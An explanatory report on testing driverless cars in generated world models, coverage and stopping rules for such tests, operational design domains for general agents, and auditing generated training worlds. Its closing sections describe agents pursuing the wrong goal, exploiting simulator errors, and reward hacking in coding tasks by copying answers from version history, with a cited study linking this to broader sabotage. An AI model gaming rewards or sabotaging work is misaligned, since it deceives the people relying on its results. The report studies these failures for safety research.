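Waymo (2026) announced its Waymo World Model in February. Waymo built it by further training Genie 3, which had learned from a very large and varied set of videos, for driving. According to Waymo, most simulation models in the industry learn only from road data collected by their own company, so they have little basis for simulating situations that the company's cars never met. The Waymo World Model can generate camera images together with readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, in the form that Waymo's own sensors produce.

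Engineers control it in three ways.

| Control | What the engineer sets | Use in the motorway cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Driving action | The movements of the Waymo car | Replay a recorded cut-in, but hold speed instead of yielding |
| Scene layout | The road, the traffic lights, and the position and behaviour of other road users | Place the van 20 metres ahead in the next lane |
| Language | Time of day, weather, or an entire scene | Ask for the same cut-in at night in fog |

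Control through driving actions matters most for testing, because software can only drive in a simulation that responds when the car leaves the recorded path. Many existing simulators reconstruct a 3D scene from recordings, and their images break down when the car strays too far from the original route. Waymo says its model stays realistic on new routes. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with lidar. A variant that needs less compute handles longer scenes, which are harder to keep stable.

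Waymo's examples, which include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, show the model's range but not its accuracy. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo gave no benchmark results or independent evaluations at launch, and none appears to have followed. Outsiders therefore don't know how closely the generated scenes follow the controls, how often they contain errors, or whether Waymo's software drives in them as it does on the road. Waymo says its software has driven billions of simulated miles, but not how many of them were in worlds generated by this model.

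Another example is a flooded cul-de-sac. The flooded-road incident in San Antonio happened two months later, and in November Waymo paused its San Francisco service because of flooding, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo has not said whether it used generated floods to test the software. If it did, a cul-de-sac would have been a poor choice, because the fault behind the San Antonio recall concerned faster roads.

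### What other developers have published

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a similar generator in far more detail. Nvidia trained it on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries and connected it to AlpaSim, an open-source simulator. In each cycle, the driving software chooses an action, and AlpaSim updates the positions of the car and everything around it and sketches the scene, with lines for lanes and boxes for vehicles. OmniDreams generates camera images from the sketch, earlier frames, and a text prompt about weather and light, and the driving software reacts to those images.

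In this design, the generator controls what the van looks like, but a recording or a separate traffic model controls where it goes. If the path comes from a recording, the van will cut in the same way whatever the car does. The prompt also changes only the scene's appearance. Asking for snow whitens the road in the images, but the car will still grip as if the road were dry unless the tester also changes the physics in AlpaSim. Without that change, a car could pass a snowy cut-in test that it would fail on real snow.

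OmniDreams generates video in chunks, which in the four-camera version are 16 frames long, or about half a second of driving. The paths of the car and the van must be set in advance for each whole chunk. In the cut-in with a closing speed of 30 km/h, the gap can shrink by 4.4 metres during one chunk. Software that would brake at once on a real road may therefore brake late in the simulation and fail the run. Nvidia hopes to shorten the chunks until the model generates one frame at a time.

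Nvidia also tested how well the generated video follows the sketch by running standard detection software on it and comparing the results with the lanes and vehicles it had asked for. The lane detector reached an F1 score of 0.83 and identified the type of lane line correctly 96% of the time. Vehicle detection scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The comparison doesn't include the same detector's score on real video, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the generator and how much from the detector.

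Quality also declines during a run. Nvidia split 20-second runs into four parts and measured the distance between the statistics of each part and those of real footage. The distance rose from 96 in the first five seconds to 268 in the last five. Nvidia reports that the quality remains decent even after minutes, but a crash in the eighteenth second is less reliable evidence than one in the third. Google acknowledges a similar drift in Genie 4, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026).

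Wayve makes more claims about testing but gives fewer figures. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a generator with several cameras and structured controls, and Wayve designed its successor, GAIA-3, to evaluate driving software. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve claims that tests in GAIA-3 closely match results on the road and that testers reject one-fifth as many synthetic tests as before. The rejection rate could have fallen from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%, so it is unclear what share of tests is still rejected.

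Xiaomi also feeds generated images to its own driving software and has generated seven-camera videos up to 45 seconds long, according to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026). Tesla says it has built a similar simulator, TTNews reports. *HelloWorld* (2026) tests a generator that produces lidar data and images for seven cameras, measuring how well it follows controls and holds up under repeated generation.

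No agreed test lets an authority compare these systems. *VehDyn* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for vehicle motion, explains that researchers first judged driving world models by statistical similarity to real video, and sometimes also by how well perception or planning software performed. A generated video could score well on similarity even if it showed a van braking harder than any real van can. A newer benchmark, What-If World, changes one physical variable in the prompt and checks whether the video changes correctly. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use.

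Waabi, a developer of driverless lorries, argues that the most direct test of realism is to compare how a vehicle drives in simulated scenarios and in identical real ones. Regulators use the same comparison, with the real runs on a test track, to judge whether a simulation is credible. Testers can stage a cut-in on a track but not a tornado, so they are least able to check the rare scenes that make a generator worth having.

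### One request, many different runs

In a conventional simulator, a tester can give two versions of the driving software the same starting conditions and the same van. In a generated world, the tester specifies less, and the driving software influences much of what happens next. Suppose the tester asks for a van that cuts in. One version slows early, and the van moves into the wide gap ahead. The other holds its speed, and the van drops in behind. The second version has not been tested on a cut-in, although the tester made the same request for both.

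*WM-Cov*, a 2026 paper by Jianxun Cui, Ping Wu and colleagues, therefore treats a scenario as a family of possible runs:

F(q) = {m, ρ, x₀, e, π_bg, p, Z}

Here q is the purpose of the test, such as checking how the car handles cut-ins. The table explains the rest.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| m | Map | A straight stretch of motorway |
| ρ | Route or goal | Stay in the right-hand lane |
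| x₀ | Starting state | Ego vehicle at 110 km/h, van 20 metres ahead in the next lane |
| e | Environment | Dusk, light rain |
| π_bg | How other road users respond | The van moves over when it has room |
| p | Prompt | "A van cuts in on a wet motorway at dusk" |
| Z | Distribution of random seeds | The source of variation between runs |

A run combines the generator, the family, the driving software and one seed drawn from Z. Even if the tester changes only the software, the run may change. A crash is therefore evidence against the software that crashed. To test another system, Cui and colleagues advise generating new runs from the same family instead of replaying the crash.

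This makes it harder to compare two versions of the software, which was one of the safest uses of the PEGASUS tests. Each version now gets its own runs, so the developer has to compare failure rates. The developer needs about 2,300 valid runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, with 95% confidence. Far fewer would usually be enough if both versions had identical runs.

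### Requested, realised and valid coverage

A generator may not produce what the tester asked for, and it may produce something impossible. Cui and colleagues therefore keep three counts. Requested coverage records the conditions the tester asked for, realised coverage records those that appeared, and valid coverage includes only those that appeared in runs fit to count as evidence. The conditions are bins, like the ranges in an ordinary coverage measure. Three ratios connect the counts:

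requested-to-realised = requested bins that appeared ÷ all requested bins

realised-to-valid = bins with valid evidence ÷ all bins that appeared

valid coverage = requested bins with valid evidence ÷ all requested bins

Suppose a tester requests cut-ins with five ranges of gap in four kinds of weather, which makes 20 bins. The generator produces 16 of the requested bins (80%), along with four that nobody requested, such as a cut-in during hail. Of the 20 bins it produces, 14 (70%) have at least one valid run. Ten of those 14 were requested, so 50% of the requested bins have a valid run.

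Multiplying the first two ratios gives 56%, which is too high because the second ratio includes bins that were not requested, so the tester should report valid coverage directly. The 50% figure also does not measure safety, since one valid run fills a bin whether the car passes or crashes.

Cui and colleagues label each run in a ledger to decide which runs are valid. The examples in the last column apply their rules to the cut-in.

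| Label | Evidence? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid failure | Yes | The van cuts in plausibly and the car hits it |
| Valid safety-critical event | Yes | The car narrowly avoids the van |
| Valid safe run | Yes, for coverage | The car slows early and nothing happens |
| Duplicate failure | Once only, when counting kinds of failure | The same crash with a slightly different van |
| Conditioning failure | No | The tester asked for rain and got a dry road |
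| Artefact or invalid run | No | The van vanishes and reappears in front of the bumper |

The ledger must include safe runs, because otherwise a car that drives well would seem untested. Conditioning failures, in which the generated world lacks the requested condition, need their own label because a crash on a dry road may be plausible but cannot count as a test in rain. A failure is valid only if it can also be replayed, so the tester has to record the prompt, seed, route and driving software for every run. Cui and colleagues accept that a claim to have tested enough is weak if the generator cannot supply this record.

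### When the tester may stop

Cui and colleagues do not set a fixed number of runs. Instead, the tester may stop when three quantities become small over the last w runs:

growth in valid coverage < ε_c

number of new kinds of valid failure < ε_f

width of the uncertainty interval for the failure probability < ε_p

The share of artefacts must also stay below a threshold, and no required bin may remain empty. The tester chooses w, the threshold and the three limits, so a developer in a hurry could choose loose values, much as an engineer can choose coarse bins.

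The second condition is the weakest. If 100 runs in a row reveal no new kind of failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of runs would reveal one. If a car faces the heavy tail of surprises that Koopman describes, even a long series of runs without a new kind of failure proves little. New failures may also stop appearing because of the generator. A generator that always draws vans from the same few angles will soon stop producing new kinds of failure, however many remain on the road.

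The third condition is stricter, but only if the runs are a random sample from the family. Cui and colleagues also propose choosing runs by a score:

score = risk + realism + new valid coverage − redundancy − artefact risk

The tester gives each term a weight. Choosing risky runs first is a sensible way to find failures, but it inflates the share of failures among the chosen runs. The tester therefore needs a separate random sample to estimate the failure probability.

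In a demonstration on one scenario family, WM-Cov stopped after 66 runs and coverage-only selection after 109. The stopping rule was based on coverage, new kinds of failure and artefacts, but not on the width of the uncertainty interval. Even if a car passed 66 random runs without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as one in 22 at 95% confidence. This is far above the one-in-a-thousand target, which required 3,000 cut-ins.

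### Picking out the failures that count

Cui and colleagues first tried their method on 1,219 events from TeraSim, a program that generates dangerous traffic in the simulator SUMO. They labelled 230 as valid failures, 299 as valid safety-critical events and 690 as artefacts. A tester who counted every collision and emergency stop among these events as evidence would have been wrong about more than half of them.

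They then compared ways of choosing 100 of the events.

| How the events were chosen | Coverage score | Valid failures | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.236 | 15 | 55 |
| By coverage alone | 0.243 | 17 | 58 |
| By risk alone | 0.092 | 100 | 0 |
| By realism alone | 0.150 | 100 | 0 |
| By the WM-Cov score | 0.229 | 99 | 0 |

Choosing events by coverage alone did no better than choosing at random, which would on average give about 19 valid failures and 57 artefacts in a selection of 100. This is probably because a few events fill every bin that the collection can fill, and after that coverage gives no reason to prefer one event over another. Ordinary coverage scores could have the same problem on other generated tests.

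The result is less impressive as evidence for WM-Cov because its score subtracts points for artefact risk, which Cui and colleagues set high for events they regard as artefacts. Avoiding those events was therefore close to guaranteed. The experiment shows that a program can skip bad events once someone has marked them, but not that it can recognise them. Choosing by risk or realism alone also avoided every artefact. WM-Cov's advantage over those two methods was broader coverage, but random choice scored slightly higher on coverage than WM-Cov did.

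The collection contains 230 collisions, 140 with pedestrians and 90 with vehicles, and 230 valid failures. It also contains 989 hard-braking events, the same number as the other two labels have in total. Every collision therefore seems to have been labeled a valid failure. If so, the experiment never tested the most important case, a collision that the simulator caused. None of the 230 is labeled a duplicate, although a developer would want to know whether 99 valid failures come from 99 separate problems or two recurring ones.

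Cui and colleagues built the second collection to resemble the output of a world model, with a mix of valid failures, duplicates and artefacts. They included artefacts that looked dangerous, so choosing by risk alone now selected 25 artefacts and 61 valid failures. WM-Cov selected 76 valid failures and no artefacts, and covered all six kinds of failure. Random choice did almost as well, with 71 valid failures, seven artefacts and five kinds of failure.

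Cui and colleagues also raised the share of misleading events in such collections from 10% to 55%. Choosing by risk then selected an average of 67 artefacts out of 100, up from 26, while WM-Cov still selected none. WM-Cov's results barely changed across 16 settings of the weights. These tests show that the selection rule is stable when the labels are right. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the tests do not show how often any deployed world model produces artefacts. The 57% from TeraSim does not measure this either, because SUMO calculates traffic movements and does not generate camera images.

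How far people agree on the labels is therefore crucial. Cui and colleagues checked a blind sample of 141 cases against a written rubric, and the labels matched in only 41%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches, was 0.281:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 18% agreement. Most of the disputes were about whether a failure was a duplicate, and there was complete agreement on artefacts. The low kappa therefore undermines the stopping rule, which depends on deciding whether a failure is new, but not the counts of artefacts. The reviewers were also the authors, one of whom works for the carmaker Changan, which helped fund the research, so an outside check would be stronger evidence.

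### What 360 requested runs produced

The third experiment used a real image generator, WorldDreamer, which produces the camera images in DriveArena. DriveArena's traffic program moves the vehicles and checks for collisions. Cui and colleagues connected two research driving models, UniAD and VAD, and requested runs of 5 and 7.5 seconds with six prompts, including a foggy dawn with cyclists, a lane closed for construction and an aggressive cut-in near a crosswalk. They requested 15 runs for each combination of model, prompt and length, or 360 in total. Of these requests, 304 produced complete runs and 56 produced only partial ones.

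| | Complete 5-second runs | Complete 7.5-second runs |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 84 of 90 | 58 of 90 |
| VAD | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |

Longer runs were incomplete more often, including 50 of 180 at 7.5 seconds. UniAD seems much worse than VAD at that length, but 15 of its 32 incomplete runs come from one combination, the default cloudy prompt, in which UniAD never responded. Without that combination, it completed 58 of 75 runs (77%), close to VAD's 80%. Cui and colleagues rightly decline to rank the two by safety on this evidence.

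They repeated two of the prompts on different routes and got 74 complete runs out of 80. This time UniAD completed 18 of its 20 longer runs, including at least eight of the ten with the cloudy prompt. Something other than the prompt itself had gone wrong in the first set of runs. A tester who recorded only the prompts would have counted all 15 failed runs as tests of UniAD in cloudy weather.

Incomplete runs can bias the results as well as reduce their number. If runs tend to break off in heavy traffic, the complete ones will contain too much light traffic, and the car will look safer than it is. WM-Cov keeps partial runs in the record, which at least lets the tester check for this bias.

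But a run can be complete even if the requested conditions never appeared. Here "fully realised" means only that the 304 runs have complete logs and responses from the driving model. The foggy dawn may have had no fog and no cyclists. Cui and colleagues say they did not separately evaluate how the generator responded to its reference images, and they do not offer the result as a test of visual realism. The 84% is therefore a completion rate. The first ratio in their method counts the requested conditions that appeared, and they did not measure that ratio for fog, rain or cyclists.

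Measuring what a generated video shows would require a person or a program to look at the images. Nvidia's method of running a detector on the video could confirm a van's position and the lane markings. Weather is harder to check because the request is vague. Waymo's examples of language control offer six times of day and five kinds of weather, including "rainy", but an operational design domain (ODD) may set its limit at 2.5 mm of rain an hour. A tester can use the layout control to place a van 20 metres ahead, but cannot be sure that "rainy" will produce rain within that limit.

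The checking program should also be independent of the models used to build the generator. Nvidia used a vision-language model to caption its training videos. If that model labeled every wet road as rain, OmniDreams could learn to generate a wet road without falling rain when the prompt specifies rain. If the same model were then used to check the video, it would label the scene as rain and miss the error.

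The driving software also needs a different origin from the generator. Nvidia has turned OmniDreams into a driving model, which collided in 4.2% of test scenes reconstructed from real ones, compared with 6.9% for a larger Nvidia model. In worlds generated by OmniDreams, this driving model might score too high, because it learned from the same videos as the generator and could handle the generator's mistakes unusually well. Comparing its results in generated and reconstructed scenes with those of an unrelated driving model would help to reveal this.

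## Stating an intended domain for a general agent

A driverless-car tester can justify asking a generator for a cut-in in light rain because the car's operational design domain (ODD) includes wet motorways. A general agent has no fixed job, so its tester has no equivalent specification. Someone would first have to write down where the agent should work and what it should do there, and it is unclear whether anyone can do this for a system built to do almost anything.

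### The case for a stated domain

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), from the security firm Trail of Bits, proposed extending the ODD from cars to AI systems in general, including models that handle both text and images. Khlaaf argued that most audits examined a model's general properties without specifying its intended use.

Risk combines the likelihood of a hazard with its severity, and both depend on the use. A model that misreads a photograph of a mole does no harm in an app that sorts holiday pictures, but in a clinic it could delay cancer treatment. Khlaaf calls evaluating the risk and safety of a model with no stated use "intractable" because it has so many possible applications. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle.

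Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use, covering five categories. The examples for a household robot are illustrative.

| Category | What it includes | For a household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Fields such as health, law or finance | Fetching and tidying in a home |
| Users and agents | People who use, supervise or supply data to the system, or whom it affects | Residents, visitors, a remote operator |
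| Vector | The part of the system where harm can enter, such as a sensor, the training data or an interface | Camera, spoken commands |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, race, language and others | A resident in a wheelchair |
| Assets | Data, money, equipment and other property | Video of the home, glassware |

The assessor then looks for hazards that arise when the categories interact. In one of Khlaaf's entries, a skin cancer classifier trained on images that under-represent some groups is used on non-white skin. The application is health, the vector is the training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the likely harm is a missed cancer. Khlaaf rates the risk as critical in severity and probable in frequency. The assessor records changes that would reduce the risk, recalculates the rating and repeats the process. Khlaaf leaves open how to determine the frequency,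 so for now assessors have to use their judgement.

The argument is right about risk but goes too far about testing. A tester can find out whether a model will explain how to make a poison without knowing who will use the model, but estimating the expected harm requires knowing how often people will ask. As with a car's death rate, tests can measure the chance of harm in each situation, but estimating how often each situation arises requires a stated use.

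The five categories also serve a different purpose from a car's ODD. They help an assessor search for hazards, but a category like "health" has no boundary that a program could check. A tester needs attributes with values, such as "rain below 2.5 mm an hour".

### How aviation split the domain in two

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2024), adapted the ODD to machine learning in the second issue of its concept paper on AI, which sets out what the agency expects to ask of applicants but is not yet binding. Carmakers use one domain, but the paper uses an operational domain for the conditions in which the whole system should work and an ODD for those in which the machine-learning part should work. The operational domain is closer to a car's ODD, although ISO uses "operational domain" for any set of operating conditions.

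Suppose an aircraft has a camera system that finds the runway. The system's domain might list airports, weather and times of day, which is too coarse for engineers training an image model. The model's ODD adds parameters such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Its ranges can be narrower than the system's. For example, the model might need better visibility than the aircraft does, with other equipment taking over below that limit. EASA also allows a few ranges to be wider, so that training on conditions the model won't meet in use improves its performance.

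The model's ODD applies to its data as well as its operation. The developer must collect training, validation and test data in accordance with the ODD, then check that the data are complete and representative. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) builds the domain from the dimensions of the data, and contrasts this with the scenarios carmakers work from. The aviation approach is more useful for generated worlds because it lets an auditor compare the contents of training with a document.

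EASA also names the ways in which data can fail to fit:

- An outlier has a value outside the range of at least one parameter, such as an image that is too dark.
- A novelty is inside every listed range but would be outside if the developer had listed a further parameter, such as glare from a wet runway.
- An inlier is bad data that an error has placed inside the ODD, such as a Fahrenheit temperature recorded as Celsius.

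A program can catch outliers by comparing numbers. A novelty passes that check by definition, so finding one is evidence that the specification was incomplete. Generated worlds could produce many inliers, such as a dim room that the generator's records describe as bright.

Showing that the specification is good enough remains hard. According to Stefani et al. (2026), applicants must demonstrate that the ODD is complete, which includes verifying the system across all relevant operating conditions. This requirement covers both whether the ODD lists every relevant condition and whether the system has been verified under those conditions. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA doesn't specify the tools or processes for meeting its objectives, and proposes deriving the model's ODD step by step from a description of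 the intended operation, the system's domain and a breakdown of its functions.

EASA followed the concept paper with a proposal for detailed specifications on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this generic framework to individual areas of aviation.

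The 2024 paper excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions, so it would still not cover an agent that practises in generated worlds. Such an agent has no fixed data set to compare with the ODD. Its actions determine which parts of a world it sees, so two agents in the same generated house could collect quite different experience.

### What agent developers might write down

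Proposals from 2025 and 2026 for AI agents differ in what they ask developers to specify. The 2025 survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* found that studies of household agents used "generalisation" in quite different senses. It recommends placing every claim of generalisation in a hierarchy of domains and tasks. One study might then claim only "household, object manipulation, indoor" and another "household navigation". This would stop a developer from presenting success at one as success at both, but the hierarchy leaves out conditions such as light or the presence of children.

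*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) goes further for agents built on language models. The developer describes the context and knowledge that bound the agent's work, what its tools can change, and how its actions are verified and approved. These boundaries turn a general model into what the paper calls a "Job Performer". Each task is specified in detail only at runtime, when the model interprets a new event within those boundaries.

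*Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* (Stettinger) combines the operational design domain (ODD) with behaviour competency (what the system must be able to do) to assess AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design* (Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang) presents a process for building an ODD taxonomy for intelligent systems in more than one kind of environment.

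### Objections, and how far the replies go

Many agents have no specific intended use to assess. The makers of Muse, a commercial assistant, promote it for uses ranging from "everyday tasks to personal goals". *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) classifies agents as general-purpose or domain-specific by the range of tasks they support. It counts command-line agents such as Claude Code as general-purpose because they can edit files, run commands and use the internet.

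Khlaaf proposes defining a separate domain for each deployment. A hospital that uses a general model to book appointments can write a domain for booking appointments, whatever else the model could do. This works when an organisation gives the agent a specific job, but not when a company sells an assistant to millions of people for any purpose, because that deployment covers everything the model can do. Khlaaf's sample list has 17 fields of application, and assessing each one separately would still treat all of medicine as one use. The seller would have to limit what the product can be used for or admit that most of its uses are unassessed.

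Users also set the tasks. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "execute the bank transfer that I emailed Alice about". The amount and the payee are in an email that the developer has never seen, so the developer could not have listed this task in advance.

The developer can instead limit the agent's tools and permissions. For example, the agent might be allowed to make payments of up to €100, and only to payees the user has already saved. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) treats the software around the model, which supplies its context and tools, as a separate layer to govern. Such limits are in one respect firmer than a car's ODD, because this software can check the exact tool and amount in each call, whereas a car has to estimate how hard it is raining.

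Limits of this kind have gaps too. Sixty payments of €99 would each pass a €100 limit, so the check must account for earlier payments. *Sapien* proposes a "stateful" policy engine, which in software means one that keeps track of what has already happened. A single tool, such as a command line, can also have almost unlimited effects. A robot has the same problem as the car, since a rule against handling knives works only as well as the robot can recognise them.

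Road engineers can start from ISO's taxonomy of attributes, but no equivalent has been agreed for agents. OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* suggests that typologies by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain of operation and scale of impact could build on its work. Another option is to list excluded conditions, since people may agree on what an agent must not do before they agree on how to describe everything it may meet. On its own, such a list is a permissive ODD, which includes every condition its writer forgot to exclude, so exclusions are safer when added to a list of permitted conditions.

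The last objection is that a specification might limit training to the worlds its writer could imagine. Some researchers expect agents to become general by practising in varied worlds that nobody specified in advance, and SIMA 2's improvement in landscapes where it had not practised gives this view some support. But the specification only has to limit where people use the agent. EASA's wider ranges already let a model train beyond the conditions of its use. Training can therefore be as varied as the developer likes, provided that it includes the specified conditions or that tests show the agent can handle them without practice.

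### Where an agent trains, is tested and works

That reply depends on keeping three domains apart. Let T be the conditions in training, E those in the tests, and U those in use. Three differences between them matter:

- U − E contains the conditions the agent will meet without anyone having tested it there.
- U − T contains the conditions it will meet without having practised in them.
- E − T contains the tests that show how well it copes with unfamiliar conditions.

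Suppose a robot trains in rooms lit to at least 50 lux, testers try it down to 20 lux, and its owner uses it down to 5 lux. The tests between 20 and 50 lux show whether its skill carries over to rooms dimmer than those it trained in, but no one has tested it between 5 and 20 lux.

One list of attributes can describe all three domains for a car because they all consist of roads, even when the values differ, as they did for the driving model trained in Singapore and tested in Boston. If someone adapted SIMA 2 to run a household robot, the records of its video-game training might describe levels and enemies, while the description of the home would need to include wet floors and toddlers. An auditor can't calculate U − T from descriptions that use different attributes, so they have to choose one set, normally the attributes that matter in use, and label the training worlds with it.

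### A specification for a household robot

Here is an illustrative specification for a robot agent that moves objects around a home. It has six attributes with five values each.

| Attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Room | Kitchen; living room; bedroom; bathroom; hallway |
| Light, in lux | 5–20; 20–50; 50–150; 150–500; 500–2,000 |
| Floor | Bare and dry; wet patch; carpet; loose rug; scattered objects |
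| Others present | Nobody; one adult; several adults; one adult and one child; one adult and one pet |
| Object to move | Towel; book; empty glass; full cup; pan of up to 3 kg |
| Task | Pick up from the floor; take from a shelf; put on a table; put in a cupboard; carry to another room |

A general agent's ODD needs a row for the task because users choose what the agent does. A car's ODD has no such row because the task is always driving. The other rows in the agent's ODD describe the surroundings and the object.

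The specification is restrictive, so a child without an adult puts the robot outside its domain. It includes all 15,625 combinations of the listed values, so the developer is claiming that the robot can carry a full cup over a loose rug at 10 lux with a child and an adult in the room. A developer who can't support that claim has to add a rule linking the attributes, as in ISO's example of a lower speed limit in rain. This specification omits such rules to keep the arithmetic simple.

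Two short lists complete the domain statement. The first allows the robot to open cupboards and interior doors but forbids it to turn on the hob, unlock the front door, buy anything or send video out of the home. The second requires it to stop if it detects smoke, an open flame or a person lying on the floor. The table has no rows for these three conditions, so without the second list the robot could keep moving books while the kitchen was on fire. The tests must also include smoke, because the robot has to recognise it before it can stop.

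A resident may also ask for something vaguer, such as getting the flat ready for visitors. The robot can do the parts covered by the five tasks and has to decline the rest, so it is much less general than the model that controls it. The same model could work in a warehouse with a different domain table, but its results in the home would support claims about the warehouse only for conditions that both tables include.

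## Auditing generated training worlds with driving-test methods

An auditor with the household robot's specification knows which conditions to look for in its training worlds. Driving engineers have methods for checking whether scenarios cover such a list, but they developed these methods for testing. If a test set leaves out a condition, the tester fails to discover a fault the car already has, whereas an agent trained without that condition, or with a bad simulation of it, may learn the wrong behaviour.

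There appears to be no published audit of training worlds made by a learned generator, although a thorough search might find one. The closest work concerns worlds built by programs or by hand. Much of the evidence on how gaps in training affect behaviour comes from simple video games.

### What an agent learns from a gap

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the far right. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. In every training level, reaching the end had also meant getting the coin, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals. Langosco and colleagues call this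 goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

The levels varied a great deal in other ways. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained its agent on 100,000 of them. A measure of how much the layouts differed would have given a high score, while this small table would have shown the problem:

| | Coin there | No coin there |
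|---|---|---|
| End of the level | Every training level | None |
| Anywhere else | None | Every training level |

Because two of the four cells were empty, training could not separate the coin from the place. But an auditor would draw this table only after wondering whether the coin's position mattered, just as a driving engineer must think of wet roads before a coverage score can show they are missing.

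A pass rate can also hide that an agent has learned the wrong goal. In the 2023 replication, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed at random, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The replication's agent was moving right rather than looking for the coin, which often lay in its path, and it kept going when it missed one.

A few counterexamples can be enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins throughout it.

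Other tasks were harder to fix. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then widened the area where the cheese could be. The mouse kept relying on location until the area was quite large. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. An auditor who recorded each target's shape but not its colour would have had no warning of this.

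Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how common counterexamples have to be to stop agents from pursuing the wrong goal. They trained agents in three maze games on levels drawn at random from a fixed mix. In two games, the agents pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the levels distinguished the two goals. In the third, 1% was enough.

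Their theory explains why rare counterexamples may not work. If scores run from 0 to 1, then

average score lost by pursuing the wrong goal ≤ share of levels that tell the goals apart

Training never reaches the best possible score exactly. If it stops within 1% of that score and the goals lead to different behavior in only 1% of levels, an agent could fail every one of those levels and still look fully trained.

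### Errors that the agent learns to use

Simulator errors pose a different danger in training than in testing, because an agent in training learns to repeat whatever earns reward. Suppose closed doors in a generated house are solid except in one kind of hallway. A robot training there would find that the shortest route goes through one of those doors, and would keep taking it. A car under test might meet a similar error only once, and the tester could discard the run.

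*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a learned world model as exploitable if one way of behaving scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. The paper proves that if an agent can choose among a continuous range of behaviours, any two models will order some pair of behaviours oppositely, except in trivial cases or when they rank every behaviour identically. Low prediction error does not prevent this. The proofs cover only finite sets of situations and actions, and the paper contains no trained agent, but it notes that robot controllers optimised in simulation "routinely exploit discrepancies with real-world physics".

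The clearest recent cases come from coding environments. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of AI agents, describes tasks that leaked their own answers. In one set, the agent had to repair a program, but the project's version history contained the correct repair, so an agent could look it up and collect the reward without learning to repair anything. *Avalon-M1* also cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that learned such tricks in real coding environments later misbehaved more broadly, including by sabotage. A flaw in one training world may therefore affect behaviour far outside it.

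### Describing the worlds

The three scenario levels carry over only partly. A developer can still write a functional scenario, such as "the robot carries a full cup to another room while a child is present", and a logical scenario with ranges for light and distance. But no one can write the concrete scenario in advance, because the generator fills in whatever the prompt leaves out and the robot's movements influence what comes next.

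When a learned generator makes the worlds, the auditor has to work out the concrete values afterwards from a recording. Worlds built by ordinary programs don't have this problem. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,170 training worlds for agents that carry out long computer tasks, such as rebuilding a damaged sales database. A program creates each world from a random seed, and the same program, seed and size always give the same world.

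A logical scenario also needs more detail for training than for testing. It should state the range of each parameter and how often each value occurs. A driving engineer can test dangerous cut-ins far more often than they occur on the road and correct for this when estimating a failure rate. But an agent learns from the mix it is given, and correcting the statistics afterwards does not change what it learned.

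### Counting the conditions

Coverage measures transfer to generated training worlds better than any other counting method, and Hu and colleagues already use one. They label every world on 19 attributes and require each valid pair of values to appear in at least one accepted world. To fill gaps, they choose the next world that adds the most missing pairs, as some driving tools do with scenarios. Several of the 19 attributes, such as the licence of the source material, can hardly affect what an agent learns. Hu and colleagues say the attributes that matter describe what the agent must repair and how.

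Checking one attribute at a time is much weaker. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026), a dataset of 3D environments, reports a good balance on each attribute it examined, including camera viewpoint and art style. A set of generated homes could have equal numbers of all five rooms and all five light levels, yet include only five of the 25 pairs of room and light, because each room always had the same light level (every bedroom was dark, for example).

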